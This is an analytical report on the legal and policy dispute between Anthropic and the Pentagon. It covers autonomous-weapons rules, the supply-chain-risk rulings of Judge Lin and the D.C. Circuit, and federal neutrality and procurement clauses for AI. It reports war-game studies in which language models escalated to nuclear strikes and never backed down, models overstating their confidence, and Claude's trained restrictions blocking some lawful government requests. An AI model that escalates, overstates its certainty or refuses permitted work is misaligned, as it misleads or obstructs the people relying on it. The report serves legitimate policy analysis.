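The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". No treaty specifically bans them either, though the ordinary law of war applies to every weapon. The main American rules are in a U.S. Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are close to what Anthropic refused to allow, and the directive sets out how to get them approved.

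Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 government paper, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and varies with the weapon and the circumstances. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually or approve each shot. For example, a commander might meet the requirement by studying an armed drone's test results and the civilian traffic in a particular valley, then sending the drone to destroy radars there for two hours.

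Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for not explaining what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". American allies are not much more precise. Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

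The procedural rules are firmer. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. If its software changes, including through machine learning, the tests start again. Lawyers must review it for compliance with the law of war. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before deployment. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, is one of the three who must approve development.

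Some systems skip the senior review, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons, so it may not apply to Claude if Claude ranks possible targets and an officer picks one. Anthropic's ban would not have covered that use either, as long as the officer made the decision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software running the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

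The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, unlike a statute, without asking Congress, though it must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days. Congress also requires notice of waivers and, through 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these provisions lets the committees stop a change. Breaking an internal policy also might not make a use unlawful, so a contract that permits "any lawful use" may not bind the Pentagon even to the current directive. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* similarly complained that the department could at any time change many of the rules on both prohibited uses.

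On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued a new one without announcing it.

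The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. If Anthropic had accepted the clause in February, it would have been relying on rules that the president ordered rewritten in June.

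### How reliable are language models in military decisions?

Amodei based his doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons on Anthropic's training and testing. Most of the public evidence comes from war games, which test a model's judgment in a crisis, not its ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary countries, testing five models in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games,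 and no model chose to give way.

These results are a good reason not to give a model control of a nuclear crisis, but they are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons in general. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, no real lives were at stake, and the rules of a game can make escalation look attractive. The models in both studies are older than those now on sale. A military also might not use a language model to recognise targets. The US government argued in 2018 that automatic target recognition could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, but it was discussing autonomous weapons generally, not chatbots.

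Overconfidence is a more general problem. Just Security describes a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. An officer who sees "90 per cent certain" beside a target may approve a strike that they would have rejected if the figure had been more accurate. Overconfidence would also put innocent people on the list in the surveillance example.

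The military runs the tests that would settle the matter. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department discloses little about which weapons go through its review. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Amodei was right about Claude, or whether he would still be right about December's models.

### Law, command and vague contracts

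If Amodei's technical objection was right, the Pentagon's own tests should have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, since the directive requires robust systems whose technology the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Anthropic's ban would then restrict the Pentagon little, but also add little protection. If Claude passed the tests, Anthropic would have lost that objection. The ban matters most when officials waive the review, or weaken or rush the tests. That is a reasonable concern during a war, though it is more about the Pentagon than about Claude.

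The government would prefer to rely on its commanders. The White House memorandum makes them responsible at every level for respecting civil liberties, and traces the military's authority through a chain of command that begins with the democratic process. Unlike Anthropic, commanders answer to courts, inspectors and elected officials for a decision about a raid. This accountability works better for weapons than for surveillance, because a bad strike leaves wreckage and witnesses, while people seldom learn that an agency bought their data. Laperruque and Ringrose note that this secrecy makes the practice hard to challenge in court. Even with weapons, it is hard to punish a commander who relied in good faith on a system that had passed its tests.

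The government's complaint about vagueness is stronger. It is unclear whether Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming aircraft while a sailor watches, or whether its ban on mass surveillance of Americans covers a file of foreign phone records that includes some American numbers. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand, and should not have to guess how a software company will read its own contract. Even a Lawfare writer who called the government's treatment of Anthropic "a gross abuse" advised the company that its red lines "need some refinement".

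But "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a "substantial" volume of personal data are no clearer. The practical difference is that the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret those phrases, so an officer can get an answer in-house. Better drafting would remove much of the uncertainty in a private contract. The parties could borrow the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, list the defensive systems it exempts, and say how many Americans' records a model may combine. They would still disagree over who should set the limit.

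Anthropic's argument about what the law allows is stronger than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon can lawfully buy and analyse a great deal of information about Americans, and it can lawfully approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, though this doesn't prove that it planned to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon has shown that a loosely worded ban can cause trouble in an operation, and that its rules already forbid spying on Americans for political reasons. It has not shown that the law forbids the two uses banned in the contract, and if the law did forbid them, the Pentagon would have given up nothing by leaving the bans in.

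## Can the US government lawfully exclude a supplier that keeps such limits?

Nobody in the litigation denies that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Pentagon, but her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left it free to move to other AI suppliers as long as it followed the ordinary rules. As Lawfare pointed out, the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop a vendor. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic expire, ended it for convenience, or bought from a company that accepted the "any lawful use" clause.

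The Pentagon's lawyers told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, when its software might reach the department inside another company's product. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem. She also cited a rule that stops contractors from giving a debarred company most subcontracts above $45,000. That rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might well include the ordinary version of Claude, so the government's concern had some basis. But the government could have addressed it by telling its contractors not to use Claude on its work, without declaring the company a danger to the country.

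### What is a supply chain risk?

In 2011, Congress passed the law now known as Section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service had used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. A Senate report from the previous year had warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code in products from a globalised industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018, Section 4713 gave a similar power to the heads of other agencies. It kept much of the older definition but changed some important words.

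| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| With what result | They "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | They "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
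| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The main facts are the same under both. Anthropic openly refused to drop two contract terms. It trains Claude to refuse some tasks and will also train the next Claude, and nobody can predict a model's future behaviour by inspecting its weights.

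Section 3252 does not fit these facts well. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, which suggests that it did not consider the company an adversary. Michael argued in a memorandum that the company's restrictive terms met the legal definition because they gave it an "operational veto". But both sides had read those terms, and Lin concluded that Congress was concerned with "covert acts or hacks". Lawfare similarly describes the statute's language as "espionage verbs". If an open limit on use counted as subversion, so would a manufacturer's refusal to guarantee its radios below minus 40 degrees.

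In Section 4713, "any person" plainly includes a law-abiding American company, and "otherwise manipulate" might cover how Anthropic trains a model. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to decline to pick a human target unless an officer approved, it would have shaped the product's design to deny the Pentagon a use of it. The statute's wording arguably covers that even if Anthropic announced the change in advance and had good motives.

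Read broadly, the definition in Section 4713 also covers many other products. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and many colour photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes. Because this reading leaves out so little, a supplier's protection lies mostly in the requirements that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

The two designations also went to different courts. Congress required challenges to action under Section 4713 to be filed in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and barred other courts from reviewing such action. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California. The California case, before Lin, covered the Section 3252 designation, the president's order to every agency, and Hegseth's order to defence contractors. The D.C. Circuit case covered only the Section 4713 exclusion.

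### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked all three measures before her. She wrote in her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the president's order was broad enough to stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and that Hegseth's would have barred a company from defence work if Claude ran its customer service chatbot. She required Anthropic, which said billions of dollars were at stake, to post a $100 bond. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order.

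Lin's final ruling, issued on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She decided the case without a trial, which a judge may do only when the important facts are not in genuine dispute.

#### Retaliation for speech

To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

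The government argued that the dispute concerned a negotiating position, not speech. Lin relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that bargaining between a union and a government can raise matters of great public concern. Amodei had been arguing publicly about the proper limits on a state's use of AI, a broader subject than the terms of one contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the court that the measures were chilling professional debate about the technology's risks.

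Lin inferred the motive from the wording and timing of the orders. Hegseth denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" the day after Amodei's public refusal, and officials announced the punishment on social media before they began the formal process. The president and Hegseth both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean applying public pressure. That reading is debatable, because both men also complained about Anthropic's terms of service, and a supplier can strong-arm a customer by refusing to change its terms.

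Once Anthropic had shown this much, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, not merely that it could have. Its lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in force for two years without alarming anyone. The government had also conceded that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, so the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation.

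Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. She distinguished that case because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no retaliatory language, whereas the hostility here was in the orders themselves.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin thought the Supreme Court had settled that question long ago.

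#### Speech by government contractors

The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer. Under *Pickering* (1968), courts balance a public employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The Supreme Court later extended this test to independent contractors, in a case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised his county's officials. The test favours the government more than the ordinary retaliation test does, because an office can hardly function if it must ignore everything its staff and suppliers say about it.

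Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending or refusing a contract. It had barred Anthropic from every federal agency, ordered private companies to stop dealing with it, and made a public example of it, a tactic that works by frightening others. In doing so, the government was acting as a ruler over the public, and its counsel conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside contractual relationships.

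She added that the government would have lost under *Pickering* anyway. It had identified no evidence that Anthropic had interfered with a military operation or planned to, and its response was much too broad for a hypothetical danger, since stopping an arts agency from using Claude does nothing to protect a missile system. Her reasoning would be harder to apply to a narrower response. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract, *Pickering* would have applied, and the Pentagon's interest in having a supplier it trusted would have counted for more.

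#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment guarantees a fair procedure before the government takes away certain protected interests. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this protection, but it can when the government also removes a legal right. In *Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a law that let officials publicly post the names of excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because the government had called it an adversary and taken away its right to be considered for federal work.

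The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, so the label could not have done much harm. Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time.

Lin relied heavily on *Hesai Technology*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The court held that a firm the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company" was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before the label took effect, unless there was a particular need for haste. For example, officials freezing a terrorist group's money may act first because a warning would let the group move it. Lin found no such urgency in Anthropic's case. There was also no need for secrecy, since the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

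With advance notice, Anthropic might have corrected Michael's belief that it could switch Claude off mid-operation. On 17 March he still told the court that such interference was reasonably likely. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions.

#### The ban on unrelated dealings

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. It argued that the court should not read his post literally, since he could hardly have meant to exceed his authority. But it never withdrew the order and would not agree to an injunction against it.

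Lin ruled that the order was final and unlawful. Contractors had good reason to take it literally, because the secretary had said it took effect immediately and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by awarding their next contract to someone else. This part of her ruling is the least controversial. Section 4713 would not have helped the government, because it covers an agency's own contracts and subcontracts for the agency's work, and gives no power over software a contractor uses for other purposes, such as a bootmaker's payroll.

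#### The paperwork

The Section 3252 designation also failed on procedure. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The law required him to explain this to congressional committees, but he sent them six identical letters without an explanation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

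The government called these errors harmless, citing Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Lin replied that better information might have changed his mind, and that Congress might have acted differently if he had briefed it properly. She also found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Every document behind the designation was dated after Hegseth announced it or was written for the lawsuit, except for a contractor's background report dated 26 February, which did not support the alleged risk.

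Anthropic lost on a few points. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to issue the order. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing to carry it out, including the Federal Reserve and the Social Security Administration.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 8 April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during a war. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

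At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by President Trump, focused on AI's unpredictability. Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of its competitors.

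The government won on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that Section 4713 covers, and that this finding did not require a bad motive. Anthropic controlled what Claude would do through how it trained each new version, and its built-in restrictions had already stopped the model from carrying out some government requests. It was for the secretary to decide whether to accept that risk.

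On procedure, the majority found that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair chance to object. The majority treated any failure to give notice beforehand as harmless. An earlier response from Anthropic might well have changed nothing, because Hegseth had called his decision final four days before he signed it. But the majority's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the purpose of advance notice. Congress presumably required officials to listen first because people seldom reverse a decision they have already announced.

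The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This reasoning left out Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which was the main basis for Lin's finding of retaliation. She relied much less on the company's general views about regulation.

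The majority's reasons also do not fit together well. It located the danger in what Anthropic trains into its models when it addressed the statute, but attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to change its contract when it addressed the First Amendment. These are different problems, because a company could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses lawful orders. The best way to reconcile the two reasons is to treat the refusal to sign as evidence of how Anthropic would train later models. That suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on distrust of the company, and Lin found that this part of the government's case was closely connected with Anthropic's speech.

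#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she concluded that Anthropic did not meet Section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk. Her remarks at the May argument suggest why. According to Law&Crime, she said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", and she appeared to read words such as "sabotage", "maliciously" and "manipulate" as requiring a bad actor.

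Courts often interpret a general word in a list by looking at the words around it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it may mean tampering. On that reading, "any person" would widen the range of possible tamperers to include, say, a criminal or a resentful engineer, but a disagreement over contract terms still wouldn't count as tampering. The definition would not cover a developer that openly designs its own product, and Anthropic would win without the court having to decide the constitutional questions.

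The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* supports a narrow interpretation. It argues that Congress defined the risk in technical terms and, in the Act as a whole, preferred reducing risks to banning suppliers. It also notes that Section 4713 does not let agencies infer a risk from foreign ownership alone. It would then be odd if agencies could infer one from an American company's negotiating position.

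Katsas and Rao can point out that not every act on the list requires hostility, since a company might "extract data" for purely commercial reasons. Congress also had the word "adversary" available and chose a broader one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements about the law suggest a different kind of threat. He accepts that such statements do not settle what a statute means. Henderson's interpretation is probably closer to what Congress intended, but the wording also allows Katsas and Rao's.

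### How the courts read the same facts

#### Can Anthropic alter a deployed model?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, while the majority was concerned with the next version, which Anthropic controls until delivery.

Lin saw no sign that a hidden change to Claude would get through, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to adopt it. If the next version refused to analyse satellite photographs, for example, the testers would presumably catch this. She therefore saw no emergency that justified the government acting without notice.

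Testing cannot cover everything, though. A model may pass a thousand trials and then refuse a request because an officer phrased it unusually, and a commander cannot ask for a new version in the middle of a battle. Katsas and Rao were right to take that risk seriously. But every language model carries it, as the government conceded to Lin. Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon said it did not trust the company.

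#### What caused the exclusion?

The evidence on this question is more mixed than Lin's ruling implies. When Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting on 24 February, he demanded that Anthropic accept the clause. He did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. If Amodei had signed, the company would presumably have escaped punishment despite what it had already said. This supports the D.C. Circuit's view that Anthropic's refusal caused the punishment.

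The legal test is stricter than that, however. The government had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused without publicity, and some of the evidence suggests it would not have. Hegseth made the threat only after the dispute had reached the newspapers. His public statement dwelt on Anthropic's attitude, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

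Most likely, the refusal ended the relationship and the publicity made the punishment harsher. If so, Anthropic would have a strong claim against the ban on all federal work and the order to contractors, and a weaker one against its exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems. The rulings roughly fit this account, though neither court put it that way. The account also casts some doubt on Lin's decision to rule without a trial, since a reasonable person might look at the ultimatum of 24 February and believe the government.

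### Can a supplier be both essential and a threat?

On 24 February, a week before he signed the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without its restrictions. Lin wrote that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it". She took the threat, the Pentagon's attempt to sign a contract the day after the designation, and the White House's interest in Mythos as evidence that the government did not regard the company as a saboteur.

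A supplier can logically be both essential and a risk. A country that gets most of its gas from an unfriendly neighbour needs the gas and has good reason to fear the neighbour. Its dependence makes an unreliable supplier more dangerous. Its government might sensibly force deliveries this winter while looking for another source.

Anthropic's argument is stronger when applied to the specific threat the government alleged, that the company would secretly sabotage its software. A government that feared this would not force the company to supply more of the software, because compulsion would give the company a greater motive for sabotage and just as much opportunity. Compulsion makes sense only if the government expects the company to supply a sound product after losing the dispute over terms.

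The contradiction therefore weakens the government's case most under Section 3252, which requires an adversary who might subvert a system. It matters much less under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, in which a risk needs no bad motive. On that reading, the government can consistently say that Claude is excellent, that the military needs it, and that Anthropic's restrictions make it unreliable. The government would still have to explain why excluding the company was necessary if a compulsory order might have removed the restrictions.

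### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also says that the case raises questions of exceptional importance and that the ruling conflicts with decisions of the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit itself and Judge Lin. The conflict with Lin's decision probably matters least, since she is a trial judge and was applying a different statute.

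Anthropic's warning about unchecked power is somewhat exaggerated, because an agency head must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary. But if judges accept such findings as readily as the panel did, the requirement may not restrain agency heads much. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's fear that American businesses will face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

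Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to Section 4713 exclusions, so no other appeals court can interpret the law differently. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes, the panel's interpretation will also apply to any supplier excluded under it later, whichever agency excludes the supplier and whatever it sells.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, since it backed Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government. But the complaint is fair, because even a contractor that avoids sabotage cannot easily know which contract term an agency will later decide is essential.

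Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the decision as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, a point Anthropic had never disputed.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better argument. Thayer, who submitted the only outside brief supporting the government, agrees with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. But he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also needed to declare Anthropic a security risk.

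Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast because the court turns down most requests for full-court review, but a divided panel and a broad new reading of a federal statute do improve Anthropic's chances.

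When Morse wrote on 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. If it agrees to, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment in the meantime, but the exclusion would probably stay in force because the court refused in April to suspend it. In the California case, Lin's ruling against the Section 3252 designation, the president's ban and the order to contractors still stands, so civilian agencies are free to use Claude. The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerns only her March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

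## What do government buyers now require of an AI supplier's values?

Judge Lin's ruling left civilian agencies free to buy Claude, but the terms on which they buy any AI model have changed since Anthropic first sold to them. Agencies now ask suppliers what the government may do with a model, what the model may write, and how the company guards against accidents and misuse. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them because each touches on what a company believes. A company could let the Pentagon use its model for any legal purpose even if the model lectures its users, and a company with an even-handed model could still prohibit many military uses in its contract.

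### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The government first set rules on what a model may write. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

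Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and notes uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Suppose an official at the Department of Labor asks whether a higher minimum wage cost a city jobs, and good studies conflict. The model should report the conflict rather than pick the answer its developer prefers.

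Ideological neutrality means that models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Under that exception, a user who wants a partisan speech can have one. On a plain reading, a developer can also keep a judgment in its model if it publishes the instructions that put it there. The order told the White House budget office to let suppliers meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The neutrality principle is therefore closer to a disclosure rule than a ban. Anthropic publishes the constitution it trains Claude on, so it may find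 the principle easier to satisfy than a competitor that keeps its instructions secret, regardless of the constitution's politics.

Trump justified the order with three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third said that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These are real faults in a product, but the principle of truth-seeking would be enough to rule out the first.

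Neutrality is harder to apply because the order does not define what counts as a dogma. Its only example is DEI, which it describes as including the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a health agency asked a model to summarise the research on unconscious bias among doctors, a truthful summary would have to discuss the concept, and an official who dislikes it could call the summary ideological.

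### What a supplier must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and purchasing, issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Its director set them out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, which repeats both definitions but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must write compliance with the principles into every new contract for a language model. They should also add it to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

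An agency must ask every supplier for its usage policy, a model card or similar document, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. A model card is a developer's summary of how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. Because it must ask for the usage policy, a civilian agency should know about a developer's restrictions before it signs a contract.

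Agencies may ask for more when the planned use calls for it, for example when a chatbot will answer questions from the public. They can ask how training affected the model's accuracy, what its system prompt contains and which kinds of answer its safety filters block. They can also ask for the results of political bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics, and ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy any government other than the federal one. Vought noted that a tool for summarising cyberattacks would raise more questions about truth than about neutrality.

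Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to hand over sensitive data such as a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This protects trade secrets, and agencies lose little because nobody can determine a model's political leanings by inspecting its weights. He also accepted that a reseller may know only what the developer chooses to tell it.

Vought set no pass mark and created no central testing body. Each agency decides from a supplier's documents whether a model complies, and relies on its own staff to report bad answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for those reports. Without a shared test or a definition of a dogma, two agencies could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same answers.

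The penalties are more definite. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default, and the president's order makes the supplier pay for removing the model. Vought also told agencies to describe the requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The stated purpose is to support termination, but the wording could also support a fraud claim against a supplier under the False Claims Act, which covers false statements material to payment.

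These requirements do not bind national security systems, which are roughly those used for intelligence, weapons, military command or classified information. A copy of Claude Gov on a classified network is therefore exempt. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to such systems if practicable, but left the systems to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The requirements do cover the rest of the military, so an Army chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about housing allowances has to be neutral.

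The president called Anthropic "woke" in February, but his order on woke AI does not govern what the military may do with a model.

Vought's memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the director extends it. The order itself has no end date.

### The General Services Administration's clause on lawful use

The General Services Administration (GSA) also addressed rights of use. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of ready-made contracts from which agencies place orders, so its standard terms apply to far more suppliers than a single Pentagon agreement does. In 2026 it produced three versions of clause 552.239-7001.

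The first was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contract clause released on 6 March, three days after Hegseth signed the designations against Anthropic. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that supplied the AI. The clause overrode any conflicting terms set by the seller.

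Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had objected to the same licence wording in its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January memorandum had already required such wording at the Pentagon, and GSA's draft is dated February, so GSA officials had presumably begun writing it before the break with Anthropic.

GSA added that a supplier did not have to retrain its model or alter the weights, so the draft treated the three layers of restriction differently. A prohibition in a usage policy would lose its force. A classifier could no longer block an answer merely because the developer preferred it to, and Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise read the draft as covering filters that run while the model is in use. A refusal trained into the model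 would remain.

If a public health laboratory asked how a dangerous virus passes between ferrets and a classifier blocked the answer, the supplier would have to adjust the classifier. It would not have to do anything if the model itself declined. GSA was probably trying not to demand something expensive and slow, but it gave developers a reason to move restrictions from software, which they can adjust for a trusted laboratory, into training, where they can't make that kind of exception.

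The March draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to change the licence, including the ban on refusals, for a particular order. They could not change the terms on neutrality. An agency could thus have accepted a ban on mass surveillance in its own order, but it could not have excused a model from being nonpartisan.

#### Industry's objections and the June revision

Suppliers disliked much of the draft. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to vouch for its AI developer's compliance with every provision, even though its click-through agreement with the developer was not negotiable. This is a strong objection because the clause put the duty on the company with the least power to carry it out.

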